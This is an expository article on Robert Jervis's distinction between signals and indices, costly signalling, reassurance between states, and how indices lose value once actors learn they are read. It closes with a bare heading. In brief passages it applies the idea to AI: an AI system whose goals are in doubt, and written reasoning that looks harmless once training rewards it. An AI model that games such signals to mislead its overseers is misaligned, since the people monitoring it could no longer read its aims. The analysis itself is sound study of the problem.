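# Signals and indices: how observers judge another actor's intentions

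## What Jervis meant by signals and indices

Signals and indices are two kinds of evidence about what another actor intends to do. A signal is something an actor says or does to give observers a certain impression. An index is something observers trust because it seems too closely tied to what the actor really wants or can do to be easily faked. The American political scientist Robert Jervis (1940–2021) drew this distinction in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), a book about how states judge one another and try to influence those judgements. He had diplomats and armies in mind, but the distinction applies wherever one party has to work out another's aims, whether they are people, states or AI systems.

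Nobody can observe an intention directly. Jervis (1968), in *Hypotheses on Misperception*, started from the fact that an actor has to predict how others will behave before it can decide how to behave itself. It therefore forms an image of what they are like and what they intend, and this image may be wrong. Jervis took a state's intention to consist of the ways it feels it would act in many possible future situations, and he noted that states have seldom worked these out in detail. For example, a government may have no idea what it would do if a neighbouring regime collapsed, so even a spy in its cabinet room could not find out.

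Deceit makes intentions harder to judge, because governments that plan an attack and governments that want peace both have good reason to talk of peace. In the standard argument, as Yarhi-Milo (2013) described it in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, an act that requires no sacrifice gives the observer no credible information, because either a benign or a malign actor could take it. Scholars call messages cheap talk when sending them requires no sacrifice and doesn't commit the sender to anything. In most models of bargaining, an irresolute state copies a state that is ready to fight. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, described a situation in which the resolute state copies the irresolute one to catch its opponent unprepared, a deception that an observer who distrusts only tough talk would miss.

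Yet observers do form judgements, and large events depend on them. Casler and Yarhi-Milo (2022), in *Robert Jervis: A Leader in the Study of Leaders*, recalled an example from the opening pages of the 1970 book. In October 1962 Soviet leaders abruptly changed their estimate of the risks the United States would run to keep missiles out of Cuba. They did so because their image of the American government had changed, and the military balance between the two countries can hardly explain the shift. Booth and Wheeler (2022), in *Robert Jervis and the Security Dilemma*, quoted the question that drove Jervis's book: "why should we believe anything?"

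### The two definitions

Jervis describes signals as "statements or actions" that take their meaning from a "tacit or explicit understanding among the actors". Recalling an ambassador, for example, expresses displeasure because diplomats on both sides have long understood it that way. The sender wants to influence the observer's image of it, and the observer knows this. A dishonest government can recall an ambassador as easily as an honest one can. Any penalty for the deception comes later, when others find out and trust the government's next signal less.

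Unlike a signal, an index carries "some inherent evidence that the image projected is correct". Observers believe it is closely tied to the actor's capabilities or intentions, so they need no shared understanding to interpret it. If satellite photographs show that an army's forward fuel depots are empty, an analyst will doubt that the army is about to invade, even though no convention gives empty depots a meaning.

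Under Jervis's definitions, both signals and indices can be statements or actions. For example, a remark that a minister makes near a hidden microphone can be an index, and a naval parade is usually a signal.

In *How I Got Here* (2020), Jervis wrote that he had built the book on the work of the economist Thomas Schelling and the sociologist Erving Goffman, and that a title about signalling and deception would have suited it much better.

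Goffman's *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* (1959) treats ordinary social life as a performance before an audience. It separates the expressions a person gives, mostly in words, from those a person gives off without meaning to. In one example, a farmer's wife in Shetland served local dishes to a visitor from the mainland. She listened politely while he praised the food, and checked his praise by watching how fast he lifted the fork and how eagerly he chewed. In Jervis's terms, the praise was a signal and the way he ate was an index.

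Schelling supplied the other half, an actor who knows that someone is watching. In *Thomas C. Schelling*, Jervis (2016) recalled coming across Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* as an undergraduate and learning from it to see politics as strategic interaction, in which each side tries to anticipate the other's response and knows that the other is doing the same. Schelling also showed how a mere statement could become believable. An actor that publicly stakes its reputation on standing firm has more to lose by backing down, and its adversary, seeing this, has reason to think that it won't. Early in 1966 Jervis sent Schelling his dissertation proposal, and Schelling arranged two years of support at Harvard, where Jervis wrote the dissertation that became the book. It influenced another of Schelling's students, the economist Michael Spence, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on signalling.

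### "Believed to be"

Jervis defined an index as something "believed to be inextricably linked" to an actor's intentions. The belief is the observer's, and the definition does not require the link to exist.

The observer can be wrong about what a behavior reveals. Suppose a country calls up its reservists every September for exercises, and a new analyst across the border believes a call-up is a sure mark of coming war. The call-up is then an index for that analyst, and it will cause alarm every September. An observer can also fail to notice a real link, in which case the behavior is not an index for that observer, even if a better-informed colleague could learn from it. And an actor that discovers which indices its observers trust can try to produce them, which over time may make those indices unreliable for everyone.

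An invented case shows how much this leaves to the observer's judgment. A northern state and a southern state have fought over their border before. In one month, the northern president gives a speech promising peace, the northern army pulls two divisions back from the border, and riots break out in the northern capital. Southern codebreakers also read a private cable in which the northern foreign minister tells one of his ambassadors that the cabinet is unwilling to fight a war. Two analysts in the southern capital have to decide how much all this reveals about the north's intentions.

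Both analysts treat the speech as a signal, because the president wrote it for a foreign audience and a president who was planning a war would have given the same speech.

They disagree about the withdrawal. The more trusting analyst regards it as an index, because a state that meant to attack would be unlikely to give up the ground it would attack from. Her colleague treats it as a signal, like the speech, because the army invited television crews and the roads are good enough to bring both divisions back in two days. By Yarhi-Milo's account, an act is costly only if it uses up significant resources that the state cannot recover or severely limits its later decisions. Whether the withdrawal does either depends on the roads and on what the army left behind.

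The cable looks like the best evidence of the four, since the minister was not writing for southern readers. Her colleague doubts this too, because if the north has learned that the south can read its code, the minister was writing only for southern readers. The analysts could not settle this from the text of the cable. They would have to know what the north knows about the south's codebreaking.

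Both analysts accept the last piece of evidence, the riots, as an index, because neither thinks the northern government staged them to impress its neighbours. But they draw opposite conclusions from them. She reasons that a government in trouble at home needs its soldiers there, while he reasons that it may start a war to rally its people.

### The observer's theory

The two analysts agree on the facts of the riots but interpret them differently because they hold different theories of how unrest affects foreign policy. Jervis's definition implies that every index depends on a theory, since an observer who believes that some behaviour is tied to an actor's intentions must have some idea, however rough, of what ties them together. The theory may be no more than a hunch, such as the belief that a ruler who cheats his own citizens will also cheat on treaties. Without some belief of this kind,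 the observer has no reason to treat the cheating at home as evidence of the ruler's intentions abroad.

No list of indices can therefore hold for all observers. Booth and Wheeler similarly say that the target ultimately determines what a signal means, whatever the sender intended. Jervis thought games were poor models of international politics for a related reason. Chess has fixed rules and open play, and although poker allows for deception, its players still know which game they are in. He preferred the comparison with *Rashomon*, the Japanese story and film in which each character sees the same events differently, and he added that political actors often fail to realise that others see things differently.

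Such theories are also hard to correct, because analysts can't observe the northern government's intention even afterwards. If the southern state strengthens its border and no attack comes, the wary analyst can say that the precautions worked, and the trusting one can say that nobody was going to attack.

Jervis's later work on psychology suggests which way observers may err. Casler and Yarhi-Milo list two of the biases he catalogued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). People tend to see others' behaviour as more calculated than it is, and to overestimate their own importance as a target of others' policies. An observer with both biases should see too many signals, because acts that had nothing to do with the observer will look staged for the observer's benefit. Snyder (2000), in *Robert Jervis*, adds that actors overestimate how far their opponents intend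 the harm they cause. Together, these biases would make it harder to reassure an observer. If a friendly act looks calculated, the observer has a reason to give it less weight as evidence, because the actor may have done it to impress, whereas a harmful act that looks calculated seems to reveal the actor's true purpose. This is an inference from the list of biases and not a measured result, but it gives a reason to expect observers to be more suspicious of good behaviour than of bad.

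### The same words in other fields

"Signal" and "index" have other meanings outside Jervis's work, and much confusion comes from mixing them.

Economists use "signal" very broadly. *Signaling Games* (2007), an introduction to the economic theory, opens with the framed degree on a doctor's wall, a celebrity's endorsement of a cosmetic and a telephone message from an old friend, and counts all three as signals because each lets someone infer something useful. All three need interpretation, and people can manipulate them. The degree does not prove that the doctor is good, and the celebrity may never have used the cosmetic. Economists since Spence have mostly studied the costly signal, a deliberate act that is believable because an actor of a different kind, or with different intentions, would lose too much by copying it. Jervis might well have called the degree an index, provided that patients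 believe nobody could earn one without ability.

Political scientists disagree about how Jervis's terms correspond to the later terms "cheap talk" and "costly signals." Snyder wrote that what Jervis called signals are now commonly known as cheap talk, and what he called indices as costly signals, so costly acts are indices. Casler and Yarhi-Milo credit Jervis with being among the first to see that a signal becomes credible only when costly words or deeds accompany it. On their reading, a costly signal can still be a signal in Jervis's sense.

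Snyder's equation is useful but too simple. The intercepted cable cost the minister nothing, and no government chose the riots, yet both served as indices. Snyder also describes indices more fully, as either too costly or too integral to the actor's make-up to fake, which allows for these cases. An observer may think an actor could not have faked something because faking it would cost too much, because the actor did not know it was being watched, or because the actor was unable to fake it. The costly signal is hard to classify because the actor sends it on purpose, but the observer trusts it for the sort of reason that makes people trust an index.

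Biologists use the word "signal" as broadly as economists do. *Notes on signaling theory* defines signals as perceivable indicators of qualities that nobody can perceive directly, and gives the example of a bird that checks a butterfly's wing markings before eating it, in case the butterfly is poisonous. Biologists reserve the term "index signal" for a trait that an animal cannot fake because the trait depends physically on the quality in question. For example, a tiger shows its size by scratching a tree as high up as it can reach, and a small tiger cannot reach as high. This is close to Jervis's index, except that Jervis requires only that the observer believe such a link exists. Some harmless butterflies carry the markings of poisonous species. A biologist would deny that these markings are an index signal, but they function as an index in Jervis's sense for a bird that relies on them.

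The word "index" has an older use in philosophy. Charles Peirce divided signs into icons, indices and symbols. *The Problem of the Essential Icon* (Legg, 2008) describes these as three kinds of relationship between a sign and its object. A Peircean index is actually connected to its object, as a weathervane is to the wind, and here too the connection has to exist regardless of what anyone believes about it.

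### Legible behaviour

Legible behaviour does not fit well into either of Jervis's categories. Robotics researchers call behaviour legible when it lets an observer infer the actor's goal quickly and confidently. Suppose a robot arm has to pick up one of two cups standing side by side. Its natural action is what it would do if nobody were drawing conclusions from its movements, which is to take the shortest path. For much of that path, a person watching cannot tell which cup it is going for. The engineers can instead program the arm to swing out to the left whenever its goal is the left-hand cup, so that the person knows almost at once.

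The swing looks like an index to the person watching, because it requires no agreed code and is part of the movement that carries the arm to the cup. But the engineers added it for the observer's sake, just as a sender produces a signal.

This hardly matters with a robot and two cups, because nobody suspects the arm of trying to mislead. It matters a great deal with a rival government, or with an AI system whose goals are in doubt. If an actor designs its behaviour to make its goals easy to read, a suspicious observer, human or AI, may dismiss that behaviour as a performance. The observer has a good reason to do so, since a hostile actor that knows which behaviour looks harmless can produce the same behaviour. But designed behaviour can still be evidence of a goal. An arm whose goal was the right-hand cup could also swing left, but it would take longer and travel farther. How much an actor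 with other goals would lose by behaving the same way, and whether the observer believes it would lose anything, may matter more than whether the behaviour was designed. An observer who discounts every designed act also leaves an honest actor with no deliberate way to show what it intends.

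## When a deliberate act still reveals intentions

How much a deliberate act reveals about an actor's intentions depends on how often actors with other intentions would do the same thing, and probability theory makes this relationship precise.

Suppose that a northern state withdraws troops from its border, and that its southern neighbour wants to know whether the north is benign or hostile. Suppose also that a northern government of either kind would withdraw only to impress the south, so that the act is deliberate whoever takes it. Beforehand, the south thinks the two possibilities equally likely. Bayes' rule gives the belief it should hold afterwards:

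P(benign | withdrawal) = pb / (pb + (1 − p)h)

Here p is the south's initial belief that the north is benign, b is the share of benign states that would withdraw, and h is the share of hostile states that would. Suppose p is 50% and 90% of benign states would withdraw. If only 10% of hostile states would withdraw, the south's belief that the north is benign rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), or 90%. If 60% of hostile states would, it rises only to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30), or 60%. If hostile states withdraw as often as benign ones, it stays at 50%.

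The table adds two cases, one in which the troops stay in place and one in which the south starts out much more suspicious. In every row, 90% of benign states withdraw.

| Share of hostile states that withdraw | Belief after a withdrawal, starting from 50% | Belief if the troops stay, starting from 50% | Belief after a withdrawal, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 20% | 14% |
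| 90% | 50% | 50% | 10% |

The withdrawal is equally deliberate in all three rows, yet its value as evidence ranges from very high to none. The last column shows why it can be hard to tell whether a suspicious observer has taken an act into account. A southern government that began 90% sure of northern hostility reaches only even odds after the most informative withdrawal in the table, and it may well go on calling the north untrustworthy even though it has not dismissed the evidence. Testing whether observers dismiss an act therefore requires measuring how much their belief changed, because their final belief depends so much on their initial one.

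### What each kind of state would lose

The share of hostile states that withdraw depends on what they would gain and lose by it. In the economic theory that *Signaling Games* sets out, each kind of sender does whatever serves it best, given how the observer will respond, and the observer's beliefs match what each kind of sender actually does. An act separates the two kinds of state when

cost to a benign state < benefit of being believed < cost to a hostile state.

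Suppose the north gains 10 if the south believes it is benign, perhaps because the south then cancels an arms programme. A benign north loses 4 by withdrawing two divisions, while a hostile north loses 12 because it also gives up the ground from which it meant to attack. Withdrawing would therefore leave a benign north 6 better off and a hostile north 2 worse off, so only a benign north withdraws, and the south can safely infer from a withdrawal that the north is benign.

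Now suppose a new road lets the north send both divisions back within two days. This cuts a hostile north's loss from withdrawing to 6, so it now gains 4 overall by withdrawing. As long as the south is willing to reward a withdrawal at even odds, both kinds of state withdraw, and the south's belief stays at 50%. The two kinds have pooled, even though the withdrawal itself may look the same as before.

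A more careful south might scale its reward to its belief, so that a belief of 50% earned the north only 5. Then not every hostile state would withdraw, since the reward would be less than the 6 a hostile state loses by withdrawing. But if none of them withdrew, the south would believe every withdrawal completely, the reward would return to 10, and hostile states would start copying again. The incentives balance when two-thirds of hostile states withdraw. The south's belief after a withdrawal is then 60% and the reward is 6, equal to a hostile state's loss. Economists call this kind of outcome partially revealing, and it probably describes most diplomacy better than either extreme.

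A benign state can also respond to the new road by withdrawing more divisions. Each division withdrawn costs it 2 but now costs a hostile state 3. Withdrawing four costs the benign state 8 and would cost a hostile state 12, so the withdrawal again distinguishes the two, though the benign state's net gain falls from 6 to 2. This works only while each further division costs the hostile state more than the benign one, a requirement economists call the single-crossing condition. If the costs were equal, no withdrawal of any size would help. The benign state bears the whole cost only because hostile states exist. If the south could read its intentions directly, the benign state would gain the full 10 at no cost.

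Cheap talk costs both kinds of state nothing, so its benefit cannot be greater than the cost for one kind and less than the cost for the other. Observers therefore cannot use it to tell the two kinds apart.

Bayes' rule is undefined for an act that the observer expected from nobody, because applying it would mean dividing zero by zero. The observer may then believe anything, and if it treats every gesture as a performance, its suspicion can sustain itself. Suppose the costs are again 4 and 12, and the south will not stand down at even odds and regards any withdrawal as a trick. A benign north would bear the cost of 4 and gain nothing, so no state withdraws, and the south never discovers its mistake. Game theorists exclude such beliefs with the intuitive criterion, under which an observer gives no weight to any kind of sender that could not gain from the act whatever the response. A hostile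 north would lose 2 even if the south believed it entirely, so a state that withdraws must be benign, though a frightened government might not reason that far.

### Four ways to make a signal costly

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways leaders can make a signal costly. Leaders sink costs when they pay at the outset and cannot get the money back, as when they mobilise troops. They tie their hands when they arrange to suffer later if they fail to follow through. A president who vows on television to defend an ally will lose support at home if he then abandons it, a penalty political scientists call an audience cost.

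An honest leader should usually prefer to tie their hands. Mobilisation costs money whether the threat is real or a bluff, but a vow costs nothing to a president who intends to keep it. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though their ability to do so makes war more likely. They also never bluff with either kind of signal, which Fearon acknowledged does not fit every historical case. In *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, Slantchev (2005) pointed out that mobilisation costs the state money whatever happens and also ties its hands, because it raises the state's chance of winning and so makes fighting more attractive. In Slantchev's model, which includes both effects, bluffing is possible.

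In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) noticed that Fearon's two types differ both in when the sender bears the cost and in whether that cost depends on what the sender does later. These can vary separately, which leaves two combinations that Fearon had not named.

Quek's installment costs are those the sender will keep paying in the future, whether or not anyone challenges it. If the United States builds a nuclear base in an allied country, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an installment cost. The upkeep can easily exceed the construction cost. Quek estimated that the special facilities for American nuclear weapons at European airbases cost about $384 million in total, and that maintaining a single such base costs about $260 million a year. Future payments are also less certain than money already spent, since a later government may stop them.

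Reducible costs are costs that the sender incurs in advance but can offset if it does what it said it would. A government that builds bomb shelters spends the money now and benefits only if there is a war, when the shelters save lives, whereas a bluffing government gets nothing for them. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, President Kennedy started a civil defence programme and planned fallout shelters. Jervis had found such gestures puzzling because they cost little and did little to change the military balance, and he expected adversaries to discount them at least in part. Quek, who also tested all four mechanisms in survey experiments, argued that the shelters made an American threat more believable by reducing the harm a war would do to the United States.

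Most real signals mix these mechanisms. When Kennedy announced the blockade of Cuba in October 1962, he made a public commitment that would have been embarrassing to abandon, and he accepted the expense and risk of keeping ships at sea for what he warned might be months. He also said he had evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantanamo, which would have reduced American losses in a war.

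### Why reassurance is harder than threat

All of these signals show that a state is willing to fight. A state that wants to show the opposite has fewer good options. In *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, Yoder (2026) compared coercive bargaining, in which a state tries to prove its resolve over something in dispute, with reassurance, in which it tries to prove that its goals are compatible with the observer's. In both, a believable signal has to carry a penalty for a dishonest sender. It need not carry one for an honest sender, and a sincere public threat carries almost none.

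The main reassuring acts require sacrifices from honest states too. A state that cuts its army is less able to attack, but also more vulnerable to third countries that may threaten it. Signing an arms control treaty reassures the other side only if the treaty favours that side, since a hostile state would also sign one that favoured itself. Choosing purely defensive weapons is reassuring when offensive ones would be more efficient, which is also when a peaceful state gives up the most by choosing them. In the example, if a third country also threatens the north, a benign north might lose 11 instead of 4 by withdrawing two divisions. Neither a benign nor a hostile north would then withdraw them, so the south would learn nothing about the north's intentions from seeing the troops stay.

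A state may spend money on its military to signal resolve. The troops and weapons it buys are useful if it really does fight, so a state that is honest about its resolve recovers part of the cost.

Yoder considered the suggestion that a leader could tie their own hands in favour of peace by publicly adopting a pacifist ideology, and so face punishment at home for any later aggression. But the same ideology would make it harder to respond if another country attacked. Voters are also more inclined to punish a leader for making concessions than for breaking a promise to make them, and Yoder cited experiments in which audience costs for assurances were absent or weaker than those for threats.

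Changes in power add to the problem. A rising state has good reason to behave well while it is weak, because its stronger neighbours might otherwise act to stop its rise. In the early 2000s American officials could see that China was cooperating with US-led institutions, but also that a China with hostile aims would have done the same until it was stronger. In Bayes' rule, h was high, so the cooperation was weak evidence of China's intentions. A rising state that signals resolve faces less doubt of this kind, since it will only become more willing to fight as its power grows.

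Observers may also be unsure which issue an act concerns. Yoder's example is China's claims in the South China Sea, which could reflect national identity or a wish for fishing grounds and minerals, but could equally be a first step towards controlling trade routes that the United States regards as vital. A state that wants to reassure will offer the more innocent explanation whether or not it is true, as Nazi Germany did in the 1930s when it presented its expansion as the reunification of ethnic Germans. In bargaining, by contrast, states often do best by saying honestly which issue they care about. In the 1960s the United States admitted that it would back down over Czechoslovakia. Although this was only a statement, it conceded something, and it made the US commitment to Berlin more believable.

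Scholars known as offensive realists go further and say that reassurance almost never works. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, described the offensive realists' objection as a "Goldilocks problem". If a cooperative act is risky enough to deter hostile states, it will also deter frightened benign ones, and if it is safe enough for benign states, hostile ones will copy it.

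Kydd (2000) argued in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* that observers can still tell trustworthy states from untrustworthy ones if the trustworthy states are willing to take larger risks to cooperate. Both kinds lose equally when a partner betrays them, but an untrustworthy state that cooperates also gives up a chance to exploit the other side.

The version of Kydd's game that Yoder and Haynes used has two rounds, and in each round both states simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. A benign state gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if it betrays a cooperating partner. For a hostile state, these two payoffs are swapped. Either kind gets −1 if its partner betrays it and 0 if both defect. The first round's payoffs are multiplied by a weight, α, so that the first round can matter less than the second.

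Let t be each state's initial belief that the other is benign, and suppose that t is below one half, so that a benign state would not risk cooperating if there were only one round. A hostile state that fakes cooperation in the first round gains by it, on average, only if α is less than 2t. A benign state gains by cooperating as long as α is less than 2t / (1 − 2t), which is always the larger number. Cooperation in the first round therefore separates the two kinds whenever

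2t < α < 2t / (1 − 2t).

If each state thinks there is a 20% chance that the other is benign, the first round has to be between 40% and about 67% as important as the second. At 10% the range narrows to between 20% and 25%, and at 5% to between 10% and about 11%.

Some first step would always work, as Kydd maintained. But the most distrustful states have to judge its size very precisely, using estimates of each other's payoffs that are bound to be rough. The offensive realists are wrong about the logic but may still be right about many actual cases. Yoder concluded that reassurance is harder than threat but possible under some conditions.

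### Effort as proof of sincerity

People often have to prove their intentions without giving up money or territory. In *Undermining Mental Proof*, Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2025) argue that people do this partly by showing that they have thought hard. They define a mental proof as an observable action that a person takes to certify some fact about their own mind, such as a value or an intention.

A deliberate act can still reveal intentions in two ways. One is costly signalling. Giving something attention is an example, because that attention is not available for anything else. The other is a proof of knowledge, a procedure from cryptography that lets someone who knows a secret convince a checker that they know it, while someone who does not know it will almost always fail. An exam works similarly, since a student who can answer well-chosen questions probably understands the rest of the subject.

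A sincere apology reveals intentions through both its content and the effort behind it. The person apologising has to say what happened, recognise the harm and admit that they broke a rule. A detailed account shows that they understand what they did and spent time thinking about it. The effort may be as great for a friend who does not care as for one who does, but only the one who wants the friendship to continue expects enough in return to make it worthwhile. This difference in benefit can distinguish the two just as well as a difference in effort could. An apology fails if it gets the offence wrong, however much work went into it, or if it is accurate but seems to have taken no effort.

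A language model can now write a detailed apology from a short prompt, so the recipient can no longer be sure that its author understood the harm or spent time on the apology. Wojtowicz and DeDeo cited experiments by Glikson and Asscher in which people found an apology less sincere, and were less willing to forgive, when its author had relied heavily on AI. Using AI only to correct spelling and grammar had neither effect, which suggests that readers were reacting to the missing effort rather than to any use of AI.

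How much damage AI does depends on whose costs it lowers. If it lowers the cost of an apology to the same level for everyone who would gain the same from it, the apology no longer distinguishes them. Wojtowicz and DeDeo noted that if AI halves everyone's costs, some difference remains, but the signal works only when the benefit of being believed is smaller. In the withdrawal example, halving costs of 4 and 12 gives 2 and 6. The act then still separates the two kinds when being believed is worth 5, but no longer when it is worth 10. Making thinking easier would therefore harm trust most where the stakes are high.

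The best evidence from a real market concerns workers' ability rather than their intentions, but the same logic applies. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied about 2.7 million applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers send employers a short written proposal and a price. They used a language model to score how closely about 1.6 million of the proposals were tailored to the jobs, including all those from before ChatGPT's release. Before that release, a proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by about $26. After late March 2024, the same improvement in tailoring was equivalent to a cut of only about $15.

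Tailoring had been informative because it took effort. Before ChatGPT, workers tailored their proposals better when they spent longer on them, and hired workers who had put in more effort were more likely to finish the job successfully. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, those that took longer tended to be less tailored. Other things in this market may also have changed between the two periods, so Galdin and Silbert built a model to isolate the effect of losing the signal. In a simulated market where employers learned nothing from proposals, they hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The simulation is more extreme than the real market, where employers in 2024 were still paying something for tailoring.

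Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright showed in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* that AI can make writing more or less informative, depending on whether it improves the work of experts or non-experts more. In their experiments, job applicants and entrepreneurs wrote pitches with and without ChatGPT, and access to it increased evaluators' errors by 4% to 9% on average. But among writers from countries where English is not the main language, it helped experts considerably more, and evaluators became better at identifying them. When applicants could use ChatGPT, evaluators' demand for evidence that was harder to produce, such as background checks, also rose by about 6% to 9%. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports field experiments in which recruiters who learned that applicants were using language models placed more value on good letters written by people.

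### What a rational observer would discount

The theory predicts that a rational observer discounts an act in proportion to how easily a hostile actor could copy it, not how deliberate it looks. Researchers can test this on people and AI systems. If they tell observers that a withdrawal was staged for them, but that a hostile state would still lose as much by withdrawing, the observers' belief should not change. If they raise the hostile state's loss without changing what they say about the staging, observers should find the withdrawal more convincing.

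Such a test is easy to get wrong, because learning that an act was a performance can be a good reason to change one's estimate of h. A hostile state that would never withdraw for its own reasons might do so if it knows it is being watched. An observer who becomes more doubtful on hearing about the audience may therefore be reasoning correctly. If an experiment mentions the audience without holding constant what a hostile state would lose by copying the act, researchers cannot distinguish this reasoning from a dislike of staged behaviour.

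Observers may also disbelieve a sound signal. Yoder and Haynes distinguished objective credibility, which an act has if benign actors take it more often than hostile ones, from subjective credibility, which is how far observers actually change their minds. Formal models can establish only objective credibility. A government may withdraw its troops at a sacrifice no hostile state would accept, and its neighbour may still dismiss the withdrawal as a publicity stunt.

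## How an index loses value once actors know it is read

Actors imitate an index because observers trust it. If satellite photographs of empty fuel depots persuade analysts that an army is not about to invade, an army that plans to invade has a reason to keep its depots empty and hide its fuel elsewhere. Snyder's profile of Jervis mentions the manipulation of indices among the subjects of the 1970 book. Because an index depends on what the observer believes, an actor that learns which behaviour the observer trusts can produce that behaviour without having the intention the observer infers from it.

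At first an army empties its fuel depots near the border whenever it has no operation planned, only because storing fuel there is expensive. Foreign analysts notice that empty depots usually mean peace and start to rely on them. The index is most valuable at this stage, because the army doesn't know anyone is looking. Then the army finds out, perhaps because a neighbour stands down its troops each time the depots empty. It can now decide whether looking peaceful is worth the trouble of hiding fuel. From then on, the depots reflect both what the army plans and how well it can hide fuel, although photographs of them look the same as before.

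### Natural actions and gaming ability

In *Muddled Information* (2019), Frankel and Kartik built an economic model of this mixture. Actors in the model differ in their natural action, which is what they would do unobserved, and in their gaming ability, which is how easily they can go beyond that action. As the stakes rise, an actor's behavior reveals more about its gaming ability and less about its natural action.

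A companion paper by the same economists, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), has a version simple enough to work by hand:

action = natural action + stakes × weight × gaming ability

The weight is how much the observer's estimate of the natural action rises for each extra unit of action it sees. If the weight is zero, no actor gains by gaming, so every actor takes its natural action.

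Suppose an observer judges how peaceful states are by how many divisions they keep away from the border, because more peaceful states naturally keep more back. The number a state would naturally keep back averages 10, and gaming ability averages 2. Both have a standard deviation of 1, and they are unrelated. If the stakes are 2 and the weight is 0.5, a state's action equals its natural action plus its gaming ability. One state would naturally keep back 11 divisions and has a gaming ability of 1. Another would naturally keep back 9 but has a gaming ability of 3, perhaps because good roads let it return divisions quickly. Both keep back 12, so the observer cannot tell them apart.

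The weight of 0.5 follows from the rest of the example. Natural actions and gaming ability now contribute equally to the differences between states, so a rational observer who sees one extra division raises its estimate by half a division. This is the weight the states were already responding to, so neither side has a reason to change. In general, if m stands for the stakes and w for the weight, the two sides are in balance when

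w = 1 / (1 + m²w²).

The table gives the balance for several levels of stakes. In this example the weight always equals the share in the second column.

| Stakes | Share of the variation in actions due to natural actions | Share due to gaming ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 68% | 32% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 20% | 80% |

The observer loses information only because states differ in gaming ability, which it can't see. If every state had a gaming ability of 2, each would keep back the same number of extra divisions, and the observer could subtract them.

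An index can also become informative again because observers have stopped believing it. Suppose the stakes are 2 and the observer starts by giving the index a weight of 1, which would be correct if the states did not know anyone was watching. The states respond by adding twice their gaming ability, and natural actions then account for only 20% of the variation. If the observer cuts the weight to 0.2, the states have little reason to game the index, and the natural share rises to 86%.

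Frankel and Kartik showed that an observer can exploit this by committing to give the evidence less weight than it seems to deserve. With stakes of 1, the balanced weight is 0.68, but the observer makes the smallest errors with a weight of 0.59. By their formula, this reduces the average squared error by about 9%. The commitment is hard to keep because once states have responded to the lower weight, their actions are more informative, and the evidence would justify a weight of 0.74. A search engine can commit by writing a fixed rule into its software, but a government can hardly promise that its analysts will ignore part of what they know.

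Other economists have looked for ways to limit this loss of value. In *Scoring Strategic Agents* (2019), an intermediary combines several features of an actor into one score and shows the observer only that score. The best score underweights some features to discourage actors from distorting them. *Bayesian Elicitation* (2019) describes a decision-maker who can learn more from an agent by limiting how much of the agent's message she sees.

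Frankel and Kartik found that letting more observers see an action can leave the existing ones less well informed. Suppose the stakes in the example are 1, and a second country starts judging the same states by the same deployments and rewarding them in the same way. Each division kept back now brings a state twice the reward, so the stakes rise to 2. The first country's information falls from 68% to 50%, although it has done nothing differently. For the same reason, a bank might learn less from a credit history once landlords and employers consult it too, and developers might learn less about an AI model's aims from its written reasoning if training rewarded reasoning that looks harmless.

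The loss is greater if the actors with the worst natural actions are the best at gaming. Frankel and Kartik give the example of online sellers who pay for fake reviews and may also cut corners on quality. Hostile states may similarly be the most willing to stage a withdrawal. Suppose the correlation between natural actions and gaming ability is −0.5 and the stakes are 4. If the observer gives deployments a weight of 1, states that keep more divisions back will on average be less peaceful. This helps explain why a display that looks too good can arouse suspicion, but it happens here only because the observer gives deployments too much weight. At the balanced weight, about 0.31, a state that keeps more divisions back is again more likely to be peaceful.

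### How cues turn into displays

Natural selection can bring about the same change without any animal intending it. Biologists call a trait a cue if others can learn something from it but it did not evolve to inform them. For example, if stronger male birds fly best with longer tails, a female can judge a male's strength by the length of his tail. Once females choose mates this way, males with tails slightly too long for good flying leave more offspring, and tails become longer over generations.

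An animal cannot fake an index signal, such as the height of a tiger's scratch marks. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, trace the term to the biologist John Maynard Smith. In Frankel and Kartik's terms, tigers have no gaming ability, so an observer can trust the marks completely however high the stakes. If tigers learned to stand on rocks, the height of the marks would also depend on whether a tiger had rocks nearby.

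Most traits have no such firm limit. Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen (2018) modelled what happens to such traits in *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps*. Each male has a trait size that would be best for him if no female were judging it, and this size increases with his quality. He loses fitness if his trait is larger or smaller than this, and gains fitness if females rate his quality more highly.

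At equilibrium every male except the very worst exaggerates, yet females can still infer each male's quality correctly. A long tail is further from a poor male's best size than from a good male's, so the poor male loses more by growing it. The same kind of difference separates actors in the economic theory, and here it arises simply because the trait began as a cue.

How much males exaggerate depends on how strong the original cue was. When the strength of female preference and the scale of the costs are both set to 1, the exaggeration of high-quality males approaches 1 divided by the slope, which is the increase in the best trait size for each unit of quality. The last column, calculated from the model's fitness formula, compares such a male with one whom females rate equally highly but whose trait is the best size for his quality.

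| Slope | Exaggeration by the best males | Fitness they give up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 86% |
| 1 | 1 | 39% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 12% |

When the slope is shallow, a poor male can easily copy a good one, so good males have to exaggerate the cue to stand out, and weak cues grow into extravagant displays. Strong cues hardly change, because a steep slope makes copying hard and good males need to do little to stand out.

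If the same logic holds for states, a peaceful state may have to make an extravagant gesture because its ordinary behaviour looks much like a hostile state's, so such a gesture is not in itself a sign of dishonesty. A peaceful state whose ordinary behaviour is very different from a hostile state's can reassure its neighbours with a much smaller gesture.

### Whether honesty needs a cost

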